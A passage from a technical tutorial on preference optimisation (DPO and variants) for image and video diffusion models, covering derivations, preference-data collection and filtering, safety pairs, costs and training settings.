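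DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out circular preferences. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model makes the same assumption, but its developers can replace the reward model and keep the rest of the pipeline. In DPO, the preference model is part of the generator's loss, so changing it means changing the loss.

The pairs must also cover the outputs that matter. DPO evaluates the generator only on recorded outputs, so its loss does not measure a shift of probability towards pictures that appear in no pair. RLHF computes its KL penalty on fresh samples, so the penalty can reflect such a shift. RLHF can also use prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, since the reward model can score any new output, though it may be wrong about unfamiliar ones. Lai and colleagues note that the reward model's training pairs need not come from the reference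 model, but that pairs from a similar generator make the learned reward more reliable on the outputs it will score during training.

A third condition is that the generator $\pi$ can represent any distribution, whereas a real network can represent only some. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when the network cannot represent the ideal generator, RLHF still finds the best one it can represent, but DPO may produce a worse one, even when fresh pairs are collected during training. This is because RLHF maximises expected reward minus the penalty, while DPO optimises how well the generator's log-ratios predict recorded choices, and the best predictor need not produce the best outputs. When the network can represent the ideal generator, both methods achieve its performance.

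Finally, training has to reach the minimum of the loss, and the data have to put that minimum in the right place. If many people judge a pair and 57% choose the first picture, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of about 0.3. But most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, and the loss for a single vote keeps falling as the margin grows, so it sets no limit on how far the generator should move. A separate reward model fitted to single votes can exaggerate preferences in the same way, but its training ends before the generator's fine-tuning begins, so the KL penalty works against a fixed, finite reward.

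*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a more specific condition. According to its theorem, the two objectives agree only if the ideal RLHF generator makes the winner of every pair more probable than the loser. Suppose the reference model makes the loser 148 times as probable, the reward gap is 0.3 and beta is 0.1. The ideal generator improves the winner's odds twentyfold, which leaves the loser about seven times as probable. RLHF stops there, but according to the theorem, DPO keeps increasing the winner's advantage relative to the reference model. The original derivation doesn't need this condition if the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry, because the loss then has its minimum at the true reward gap. The theorem's description of DPO fits the ordinary case of one vote per pair, where the labels don't determine a stopping point.

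### Why a diffusion model lacks a usable output probability

DPO requires $\pi_\theta(x|c)$, the probability of a complete output. For a diffusion model, this is a total over every series of noisy images $x_T,\dots,x_1$ that could lead to the picture $x_0$:

$$p_\theta(x_0|c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}.$$

Each factor is a normal distribution whose mean is the output of a large neural network, so the integral has no closed-form solution.

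One can also calculate a picture's probability density using the probability-flow ordinary differential equation, a deterministic counterpart of every diffusion model that carries noise to images without random draws. The calculation follows the picture along this equation and tracks how the flow stretches or compresses the space around it. *FlowCPO* (2026) describes the computation required as prohibitive during training. DPO would need this calculation for both pictures under both models at every update. Lai and colleagues add that gradients sent through the entire path can vanish or explode, the same problem that DRaFT and AlignProp cut their paths short to avoid.

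### From pictures to denoising paths

Diffusion-DPO avoids the integral by applying the DPO argument to whole denoising paths. Lai and colleagues derive it in stages, starting with a reward $R(c,x_{0:T})$ for a complete path and a KL penalty between the path distributions of the two models. The algebra is the same as before, so the implicit reward of a path is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}|c)\big)$, plus a constant that cancels. The probability of a path is a plain product over its steps. If both models start from the same distribution of noise, the logarithm of the ratio is the sum

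$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}|c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}.$$

People judge pictures, not paths, so the reward of a picture becomes the average over all paths that end in it. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the winner's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the loser's, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big]\Big).$$

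This is still impractical. The average covers only paths that end at the two given pictures, and a sampler starting from random noise cannot efficiently produce those. The paths also depend on the parameters being trained, which makes the gradient noisy. And each path has hundreds or thousands of steps, which both models would have to process for both pictures.

Jensen's inequality removes the long sum. For a convex function such as $-\log\sigma$, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. A sum of $T$ terms equals $T$ times their average, so

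$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\Delta_t\Big]\Big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\text{paths}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T\Delta_t)\big].$$

Training can minimise the right-hand side by drawing one random noise level for each pair instead of visiting every step, but the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the loss. If two steps have scaled margins of 3 and $-1$, their average is 1 and the loss at that average is 0.31, while the bound, which is the average of the two separate losses, is 0.68. The gap shrinks as the steps' margins get closer and disappears when they are equal.

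One obstacle remains, which is that even a single step has to come from a path that ends in the given picture. Diffusion-DPO replaces these paths with the ordinary noising process from pretraining, as Liu, Shao and colleagues explain in their survey. To obtain a noisy version of the winner, the training program simply adds noise to it. As in DPOK, both models' steps have the same variance, so the log-ratios turn into differences between squared errors. The resulting loss is

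$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-B\,\big(D(x_t^w)-D(x_t^l)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

$$D(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2.$$

The quantity $D$ is the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image, so it is negative where training has improved the prediction. The scale $B$ combines beta, the number of steps $T$ and a noise-level weight that developers usually keep constant. The loss falls as the trained model becomes better than the reference model at denoising the winner and worse at denoising the loser.

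### One training step with numbers

In each step of Diffusion-DPO, the training program does the following:

1. It draws a preference pair with its prompt, and a random noise level.
2. It adds noise at that level to both pictures. Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both, which reduces the variance.
3. It has the trained model and the frozen reference model predict the noise in each picture, four predictions in all.
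4. It computes the four squared errors and the loss, and updates the trained model.

Suppose the errors, averaged over all the values in the image, are these:

| | Trained model | Reference model | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1198 | 0.1200 | −0.0002 |
| Loser | 0.1302 | 0.1300 | +0.0002 |

The winner's difference minus the loser's is $-0.0004$. With a scale of 2000, the margin is 0.8, the predicted preference for the winner is 0.690 and the loss is about 0.371. The loser's error is larger to begin with, but this does not affect the margin. Some pictures are harder to denoise than others, and subtracting the reference model's error removes this effect.

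The example also shows why the scale is much larger than the beta of 0.1 for text. The trained model's errors have moved by less than 0.2%. Multiplying the difference by 0.1 would give a margin of 0.00004, and the loss would be almost identical to its starting value of 0.693. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) cites a recommended range of 2,000 to 5,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. Such figures are hard to compare between papers because some authors include the factor $T$ in beta and others write it separately. *Adjoint Matching* has to double this range to 4,000 to 10,000 to fit its notation.

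The scale is awkward to tune because it controls both how quickly pairs count as separated and how far each update goes. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient of the loss as a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. Each update lowers the ordinary denoising loss on the winner and raises it on the loser, and the weight is the scale times a sigmoid. In the example, the weight is $2000\times 0.310$, or 620. According to Li and colleagues, developers compensate for large weights with tiny learning rates, such as $10^{-8}$, and by limiting the size of each gradient.

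Li and colleagues also question whether the sigmoid suits image generators. They argue that a language model can stop updating on a pair once the winner is clearly more probable, but that fine visual detail needs many small updates over a long time, which the sigmoid cuts off early. Their alternative removes the scale from the update size and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line that ends at a small positive floor, so pairs that are already separated keep a little influence. It also lets the reference model slowly follow the trained one, which weakens the link to the original RLHF objective because the penalty no longer ties the generator to its starting point.

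That link is already looser in Diffusion-DPO than in text DPO. Diffusion-DPO penalises paths, whereas RLHF penalises pictures. It also minimises a bound and takes its noisy images from a different process. *FlowCPO* describes the result as replacing the true log-probability with the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds it. The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true difference, so a larger margin does not prove that the winner has become more probable relative to the loser. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested Diffusion-DPO on points in a plane that form eight clusters, half of them marked as good. Even in this simple test, it missed the ideal distribution, and long training made it collapse.

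### The flow-matching form

Many newer image and video generators are flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, adapt the loss by converting one kind of error into the other. On the straight path $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$, the noise equals $x_t+(1-t)v$. An error in the predicted velocity therefore causes an error $(1-t)$ times as large in the implied noise:

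$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=(1-t)^2\,\|v-v_\theta\|^2.$$

Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Flow\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\big(D_v(x_t^w)-D_v(x_t^l)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad \beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2,$$

where $D_v$ is the trained model's squared velocity error minus the reference model's. A training step is otherwise the same as for a diffusion model, and no differential equation has to be solved.

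The factor $(1-t)^2$ is 0.81 when an image contains little noise, at $t=0.1$, and 0.01 when it is almost pure noise, at $t=0.9$. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that training with this factor led to reward hacking and visible artefacts. They attribute this to weak restraint at high noise levels, where beta is almost zero and the generator can drift. Keeping beta constant made training more stable and improved all three qualities they measured, which were visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. They note that dropping the theoretically derived weights also gave better samples in ordinary diffusion training.

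Li and colleagues arrive at the same loss by a different route. A flow-matching model makes no random draws, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. They replace its differential equation with a stochastic one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. Each step then becomes a normal distribution, and the Diffusion-DPO derivation goes through. The weight in front of the velocity errors now depends on $g(t)$, the amount of randomness in the substitute process:

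$$\frac{\beta T}{2}\left(\frac{1}{g(t)}+\frac{(1-t)\,g(t)}{2t}\right)^2.$$

This differs from the $(1-t)^2$ in the first derivation. The original model has no randomness of its own, so it does not determine $g$. The theory therefore does not fix how to weight the noise levels, and both teams chose a constant weight.

### D3PO: comparing the steps that the generator took

Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished images, while D3PO, published in the same year, keeps the noisy images that the generator produced on the way to the finished one. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, started from the problem of how much memory DPO would need. A denoising path contains 20 to 50 images, and each takes about 6 GB even with LoRA, so applying DPO to the complete path would need more than 100 GB.

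They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions, as DDPO does, and replace the reward in the DPO derivation with the action value $Q^*$. This is the reward that the generator can expect at the end if it takes a given step now. Each single step then has an implicit value of its own,

$$\hat q_t=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big],$$

and the loss compares the two paths one step at a time. For a pair at step $t$ it is $-\log\sigma(\hat q_t^{\,w}-\hat q_t^{\,l})$, where $w$ marks the winner's path and $l$ the loser's.

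The probability of each denoising step is an exact normal density, because the program has stored the step. But nobody can tell which of two partly denoised images is better. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other. They compare this to game-playing programs that credit every move of a won game. Each pair of images then yields one training example per step.

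The derivation has a gap here. Yang and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy omits the normalising term, which now depends on the current noisy image as well as the prompt. This term cancels only if both steps begin from the same noisy image. That is true of the first step, since both pictures start from the same noise, but not after the paths separate.

D3PO needs images generated by the model being trained, along with their denoising paths, so it cannot learn from an existing collection of finished images as Diffusion-DPO can. Yang and colleagues generated new images in every round of their experiments and used the previous round's model as the reference. They first had a program choose the winners by file size or LAION aesthetic score. D3PO used only the ranking within each pair, yet its results came close to those of DDPO and DPOK, which used the values themselves.

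To improve prompt matching, they then used preferences from 16 people instead of a program, generating two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Five raters per image then compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 300 prompts. D3PO's images won 55.7% of the choices, against 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone did not help, which shows that the rejected images add useful information. The comparison did not include DDPO or DPOK, so it does not show whether people prefer D3PO's images to those from reinforcement learning.

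### Preferences for individual steps

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO apply the preference between two finished pictures to every noise level. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, argue that this is often wrong. The value of a noisy image is the average reward of all the pictures it could still become, and the finished picture is only one of them. A noisy image with an excellent layout may by chance become a picture of a bicycle with a bent wheel. If that picture is rejected, the loss teaches the generator to avoid the layout too. In their tests, the ranking of two intermediate images sometimes contradicted the ranking of the finished ones, whether they used an aesthetic score or ImageReward.

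They also found a problem in D3PO's gradient that would remain with correct labels. The update moves the prediction in the direction

$$(x_{t-1}^w-\mu_\theta(x_t^w))-(x_{t-1}^l-\mu_\theta(x_t^l)),$$

provided the network responds to a parameter change in the same way on both paths. Take a single pixel. On the winning path the network predicts 0.80 and the random draw gives 0.85. On the losing path it predicts 0.20 and the draw gives 0.30. The winner has the higher value, so the prediction ought to rise. But the formula gives $0.05-0.10=-0.05$, and it falls. The two steps started from different places, and this difference outweighs the preference.

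If both candidates come from the same noisy image, the two predictions are identical and cancel. The direction is then $x_{t-1}^w-x_{t-1}^l$, which always points towards the winner. Starting from the same image also fixes the gap in D3PO's derivation, because the normalising terms are equal again. TailorPO, the method Ren and colleagues propose, therefore draws two candidates from one noisy image at every step, estimates a reward for each, applies the DPO loss to them and continues from the better one.

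Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) had introduced the same branching a year earlier. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how SPO draws a pool of candidates at each step and uses a step-aware preference model to pair the best with the worst. This model is a version of PickScore trained further on noisy images. The training adds the same noise to both pictures in a human-labelled pair and gives the network the noise level. Because the labels still come from clean pictures, SPO moves the questionable assumption from training the generator to training the preference model. However, the preference model compares candidates that share everything up to the current step.

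Reward models built for finished pictures work poorly on noisy ones. TailorPO estimates the reward for a noisy picture using an existing reward model, without training a new one. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model as the reward model, since it has already processed images at every noise level. This reward model works directly on the compressed representation in which the generator removes noise, so it does not need each candidate decoded into pixels.

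All three methods lose much of DPO's simplicity because they need a judge and new samples throughout training. SPO's developers call their method online reinforcement learning, so Jiang and colleagues excluded it from their direct comparison of offline DPO methods. Branching also becomes less useful late in denoising, when two candidates from the same noisy image look almost alike and the model can learn little from comparing them. When the reward model is differentiable, a variant of TailorPO uses its gradient to raise the better candidate's reward and widen the gap between the two.

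## Collecting the preference pairs

The DPO loss does not distinguish careless judgements from careful ones, so the quality of the pairs limits what a generator can learn from them. Before training, a developer has to decide who judges the outputs, which outputs to compare and which pairs to keep.

### People as judges

Research on image generators relies mainly on a few public collections of human judgements, and *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) lists Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered Pick-a-Pic through a public web application. A user types a prompt, receives two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one for the next comparison, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, raters agreed with each other more in this format than when they saw four images or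 could not declare a tie.

DPO most often uses the second version of the dataset. In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed the ties, about 12% of the total, and kept 851,293 pairs covering 58,960 prompts. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, with different guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt steers the sampler.

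This mixture is one of the dataset's weaknesses. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3, so some pairs mainly reflect which model or setting was better. The dataset still contains sexual content, although Kirstain and colleagues blocked listed phrases and banned offending users. The labels are also hard to reproduce. When friends and colleagues of the team judged the same pairs, their agreement with the original users scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random answers, under a rule that gives half a point for some ties. These judges did not know what picture the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

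Laboratories can instead give annotators instructions and show them the model's own images. For Qwen-Image's DPO stage, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators choosing the best and worst of several images for each prompt, or marking them all unsatisfactory. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, Meituan's team had annotators score six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The team used images scoring 4 or 5 as winners and those scoring 1 or 2 as losers, and discarded the 3s, so every winner was good in its own right. Six images scoring 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 could form up to six pairs.

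Annotators disagree even when given instructions. In an evaluation for *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), nine people rated images for prompt match and beauty, and their ratings agreed on which image ranked higher in 69.8% of pairs.

### Models as judges

*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Syn-Pic, a dataset built without any new human labels. The researchers took the prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated one image per prompt with each of four newer models, and scored the images with five reward models. Each image is compared with the other three under each reward model, which makes 15 comparisons, and its score is the share it wins. An image that wins 12 scores 0.8.

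They then trained SDXL with DPO on different labels and measured how many details of long prompts appeared in its images. The untrained model scored 74.65. Random labels raised this to 75.66, labels from HPSv2.1 alone to 78.04 and labels from all five scorers to 78.84. Human labels from Pick-a-Pic raised it to 76.74, but those labels were for older images, so the experiment does not show that reward models judge better than people.

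A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can also judge pairs according to written criteria, but it costs more. Karthik and colleagues estimate over $450 for GPT-4o to process the Syn-Pic images, compared with less than $20 for all five reward models. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports that adding a worse image to the candidates can change which one such a model chooses.

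Reward models learn their raters' tastes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that PickScore, HPSv2.1 and two other preference models tended to give higher scores to more attractive faces, even when the caption was only "a photo of a face". ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste, was less affected. The editing of the test images may explain some of the effect, if it produced better pictures of attractive faces.

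*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimised images directly against reward models. Optimising against PickScore produced the largest increase in exposed skin and sexual content, while optimising against HPS or ImageReward turned varied subjects into White ones. The experiment did not involve DPO, but a developer who labels preference pairs with these models uses the same scores to choose the preferred image, and those choices become training data.

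### Which outputs to compare

The simplest way to get candidate images is to run the generator several times on one prompt with different starting noise. Images from other models can add qualities that the generator rarely produces. Karthik and colleagues tested both sources with their own variant of DPO, which learns from whole rankings. Trained on its own images, SDXL scored 78.40 for prompt following, almost as high as the 79.26 it reached with images from all four models. On a 0-to-1 measure of visual quality, however, its score rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 with its own images, compared with 0.81 with the mixed set.

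A developer can also use a real photograph or a hand-picked image as the winner. In the Qwen-Image project, some prompts came with a reference image, and annotators marked the worst generated image as the loser if it differed greatly from the reference. This gives the generator a target beyond its current ability, but a photograph and a generated picture differ in grain, lighting and composition as well as in errors such as a bent wheel. The DPO loss does not distinguish between these differences. *Seeing Through Preferences* therefore searches for losers close to the preferred image, so that the pair differs in a few local details.

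Pairs from an older or different model may also show mistakes that the generator no longer makes. Suppose the old model often left out the bicycle's pedals, while the new one draws them correctly but tangles the brake cables. A thousand pairs about missing pedals would not teach the new model to fix the cables. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains that the same problem arises during training, because a language model's responses look less and less like the stored pairs as it changes, and the loss is then optimised on irrelevant examples.

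The effect depends on the size of the gap. Pick-a-Pic's images are 512 pixels wide, while many models released soon afterwards produce images 1,024 pixels wide. Karthik and colleagues report that SD3-Medium had already gone through DPO on 3 million human preferences, yet training it on their newer images raised its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.74.

### Refreshing the pairs

The textbook sets out online DPO for language models in five steps, which work the same way for images:

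1. Generate several outputs for each prompt with the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scoring output as the winner and the lowest as the loser.
4. Apply the ordinary DPO loss to these pairs.
5. Return to the first step with the updated model.

The interval between refreshes varies. The textbook describes generating new pairs at every update, while *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which tested online DPO as a baseline for image generation, refreshed its image-collection model every 40 steps. Iterative DPO usually means a few large rounds, each with its own dataset, so training can wait for people to judge the pairs.

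In the Flow-GRPO experiments, online DPO did better than offline DPO, although too small a beta could make training collapse. For language models, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that iterative DPO did consistently better. Even with fresh pairs, iterative Diffusion-DPO was unstable at first in *PrefPI* (2026), because the model could lower the loss by getting worse at denoising losers instead of better at denoising winners. Limiting that incentive, along with other changes, made training much more stable.

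He, Fu and colleagues tried to avoid using an outside judge. Their method, SAIL, first trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 human pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic. The model then generates eight images for each new prompt and ranks them by its own implicit reward, averaged over ten random combinations of noise and noise level. The best and worst images form a pair, and each round also reuses some of the original human pairs.

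After three rounds, the model scored 0.233 on ImageReward, compared with 0.206 for Diffusion-DPO on the full dataset, but its PickScore was slightly lower, at 21.00 against 21.07. Without the human pairs, the second round did worse on all reported measures, and images from different starting noise began to look alike. The model may also be unreliable at judging its own outputs. In the text experiments on preference distillation, separate preference models classified newly generated responses more accurately than implicit rewards did.

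### Choosing which pairs to keep

Eight images give 28 possible pairs for each prompt, and if all of them were used, most of the training would go to pairs that differ only slightly. A common choice is to use only the best and worst images. He et al. found that, after one round, this scored only slightly higher on ImageReward than choosing two of the eight at random (0.114 versus 0.106). *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reported a similar result for more elaborate ways of selecting pairs in online DPO for language models.

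Pairs with a narrow margin are the most likely to have the wrong label, since another rater might easily choose differently. But a wide margin is not enough to make a pair useful. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on models that read documents, also removed pairs in which both responses were poor, because neither was worth imitating. It cites research on the risks of very wide margins, but kept such pairs when the preferred response was good.

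Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, combined margin with the quality and variety of the prompts. Their filter, FiFA, gives each pair the score

$$s=\big|r(c,x_w)-r(c,x_l)\big|+\alpha\,q(c)+\gamma\log d(c).$$

The first term is the margin according to a reward model, in this case PickScore. The second, $q(c)$, is a language model's mark out of ten for whether the prompt is clear, suitably difficult and harmless. The third uses $d(c)$, the distance to a nearby prompt in a numerical representation of the text, so unusual prompts score higher. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.5, FiFA keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs and normally no more than five per prompt. These are the results on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts:

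| Generator and training data | GPU hours | PickScore | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, no DPO | – | 20.82 | 26.26 |
| Same, about 850,000 pairs | 56.2 | 21.19 | 26.37 |
| Same, 5,000 FiFA pairs | 13.6 | 21.64 | 26.95 |
| SDXL, no DPO | – | 22.23 | 26.85 |
| Same, about 850,000 pairs | 1,760.4 | 22.73 | 27.32 |
| Same, 5,000 FiFA pairs | 18.3 | 22.76 | 27.42 |

Human raters preferred the FiFA version of SDXL in 54.8% of comparisons and the full-data version in 37.0%. These ratings are better evidence than the PickScore column, because PickScore was also used to select the pairs. However, the two versions were trained with different settings, so selection may not explain the whole difference. FiFA reduces computing but not annotation, because it needs a large labelled dataset to select from and PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic.

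The filter's biases can carry over to the generator. When Yang, Kim and colleagues repeated the SDXL experiment with HPSv2's data and HPSv2 as the filter, the HPSv2 score rose from 26.85 to 27.26, but PickScore fell slightly, from 22.28 to 22.24. The margin is also an absolute value, so a pair ranks high even if the reward model strongly disagrees with the human label. FiFA then keeps the human label, even if it is wrong.

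Filtering prompts also reduced harmful images. Training Stable Diffusion on all of Pick-a-Pic increased the rate of harmful images by at least 30% for each of three neutral prompts, such as "a woman standing". Training it on FiFA's pairs instead lowered the rate below the original model's.

Two judges can disagree about a pair without either making a mistake. Suppose a prompt asks for a bicycle and a blue door. One picture may have a bent wheel and a blue door, while the other has perfect wheels and a green door. Which is better depends on whether the judge cares more about the quality of the drawing or about how well it follows the prompt. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, therefore attaches a written criterion to every comparison and has one version that allows ties. A developer who combines several criteria into one label has to decide how much each counts, or drop the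 pairs where the criteria conflict.

Another approach corrects doubtful labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin between the model's implicit rewards to decide whether to treat each pair as correctly labelled, reversed or tied. Across 57 text-based combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%.

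### Likes and dislikes without pairs

Many websites collect likes for single images, which cannot form a preference pair unless two images share a prompt. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, introduced Diffusion-KTO for such data. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(w\,(\hat q_t-Q_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the implicit value of a denoising step, $w$ is $+1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one, and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a baseline that replaces the second image. The baseline estimates how far the generator has moved from the reference model on unrelated examples. A liked image has to gain more than this general drift. The sigmoid follows the idea from prospect theory that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, with each further gain or loss mattering less.

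To test the method, they split Pick-a-Pic's pairs into single images. Any image that had won at least one comparison counted as liked, even if it had lost several others. This produced 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images, and training drew liked ones 80% of the time. Human judges preferred the resulting model to the released Diffusion-DPO model in 69% of comparisons, in a study that collected 300 responses in all. Because the likes were derived from comparisons, the study does not show how well the method works with real likes, which may reflect an image's popularity or subject as much as its quality.

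### Pairs of safe and unsafe images

In safety training, the way a developer constructs a pair can determine its label. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write prompts for 723 harmful concepts, then to rewrite each prompt without the harmful part, changing as little else as possible. The image generator produced a picture for each version. The safe picture was the winner and the unsafe one the loser for both prompts. Including the safe prompt in training helps the generator keep following ordinary requests.

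They used 15,690 pairs of prompts, trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories of harm, and merged the LoRAs. Two automatic classifiers then checked images generated from unsafe prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share they flagged fell from 51% to 7% on prompts of the same kind, and from 36% to 11% on a separate set written by people. Images matched ordinary captions slightly less well, with a CLIP-based score falling from 33.5 to 32.3. Using a black image as the winner in each pair worked less well. The classifiers still flagged 21% of images, and general image quality dropped.

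The labels depend on the assumption that the prompt determines what appears in the picture. The classifiers flagged only about half of the original model's images for unsafe test prompts, so many of the losing images in the training data may have shown nothing harmful. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reported better results on safety benchmarks from online reinforcement learning than from offline preference training.

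### Does DPO need a reward model?

The DPO loss needs only pairs, and people can supply them. But several of the pipelines above use a reward model before the loss sees any data:

| Pipeline | Source of the labels | Use of a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image | Annotators' scores | None described for the pairs |
| AlignGuard | Safe and unsafe versions of a prompt | None |
| SAIL | 50,000 human pairs, then the generator | None |
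| FiFA | Users of Pick-a-Pic | Selects 5,000 pairs |
| Syn-Pic | Five reward models | Labels every image |
| Online DPO, as in the textbook | A reward model | Labels new pairs throughout training |

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) aims to correct biased labels, and combines a small set of human labels with a larger set of synthetic ones. It still uses PickScore, which may itself be biased, to choose the 5,000 candidate pairs from each source dataset.

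In offline DPO, the reward model's biases affect which images are chosen as winners, but the model is not used after the dataset is complete, so the generator cannot keep being trained towards new images that the reward model overrates. Online DPO makes this possible again, because each round builds on the images that scored well in the last. When He and colleagues used only an aesthetic predictor to label new pairs, one round raised the aesthetic score from 5.42 to 5.53 but lowered the HPSv2 score from 26.38 to 26.35. Both scores rose when the pairs were labelled using the generator's implicit reward instead.

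### A budget for 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer generates eight images for each of 10,000 prompts, scores the 80,000 images with five reward models and keeps the best and worst image for each prompt as a pair. People then check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, with three judgements per pair. The unit costs below are based on Karthik and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that 232,000 images cost $185.60 to generate and less than $20 to score, and that a human comparison costs $0.05.

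| Stage | Quantity | Cost per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 80,000 images | $0.0008 | $64 |
| Scoring | 80,000 images | Under $0.00009 | Under $7 |
| Human checks | 3,000 judgements | $0.05 | $150 |
| All stages | | | About $220 |

These figures assume the generator costs as much to run as the four in Syn-Pic, and they exclude staff time, prompt writing and failed runs. A generator ten times as expensive would raise the first line to $640. The price of human work is even less certain. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) paid annotators $30 an hour. At that rate, $0.05 buys six seconds of work. If a careful comparison takes 15 seconds, the checks cost $375.

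A sample of 1,000 pairs is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often people agree with the scorers, but it leaves 9,000 labels unchecked. At $0.05 per judgement, having three people each check every selected pair would cost $1,500, and getting one judgement on each of the 28 pairs per prompt would cost $14,000. Each further round of online DPO on the same prompts would add about $71 for generation and scoring, excluding any new human checks.

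## Running the training and recognising failure

Once the pairs exist, a DPO run needs little beyond the pretraining code and a second copy of the generator. Choosing the settings is harder, and so is noticing when a run goes wrong, because the loss can fall steadily while the pictures get worse.

### Settings from published runs

The trained model and the frozen reference start as copies of the same checkpoint. Academic teams often use a public model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL unchanged, while laboratories often fine-tune on chosen images first. Alibaba's *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter generator whose DPO stage starts from the supervised checkpoint and keeps the supervised stage's learning rate. The team combined this with a large batch and a large beta to keep the model close to its supervised version.

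Four papers on repairing Diffusion-DPO also describe their training procedures: *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025), *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and Jiang and colleagues' work on guidance.

| Run | Generator | Pairs per update | Updates | Learning rate as quoted | Beta as quoted |
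|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2,048 | 2,000 | $10^{-8}$ | Original method's |
| Fu and colleagues | SDXL | 2,048 | 2,000 | $10^{-9}$ | Original method's |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2,048 | 1,000 | $2.048\times10^{-8}$ | 5,000 |
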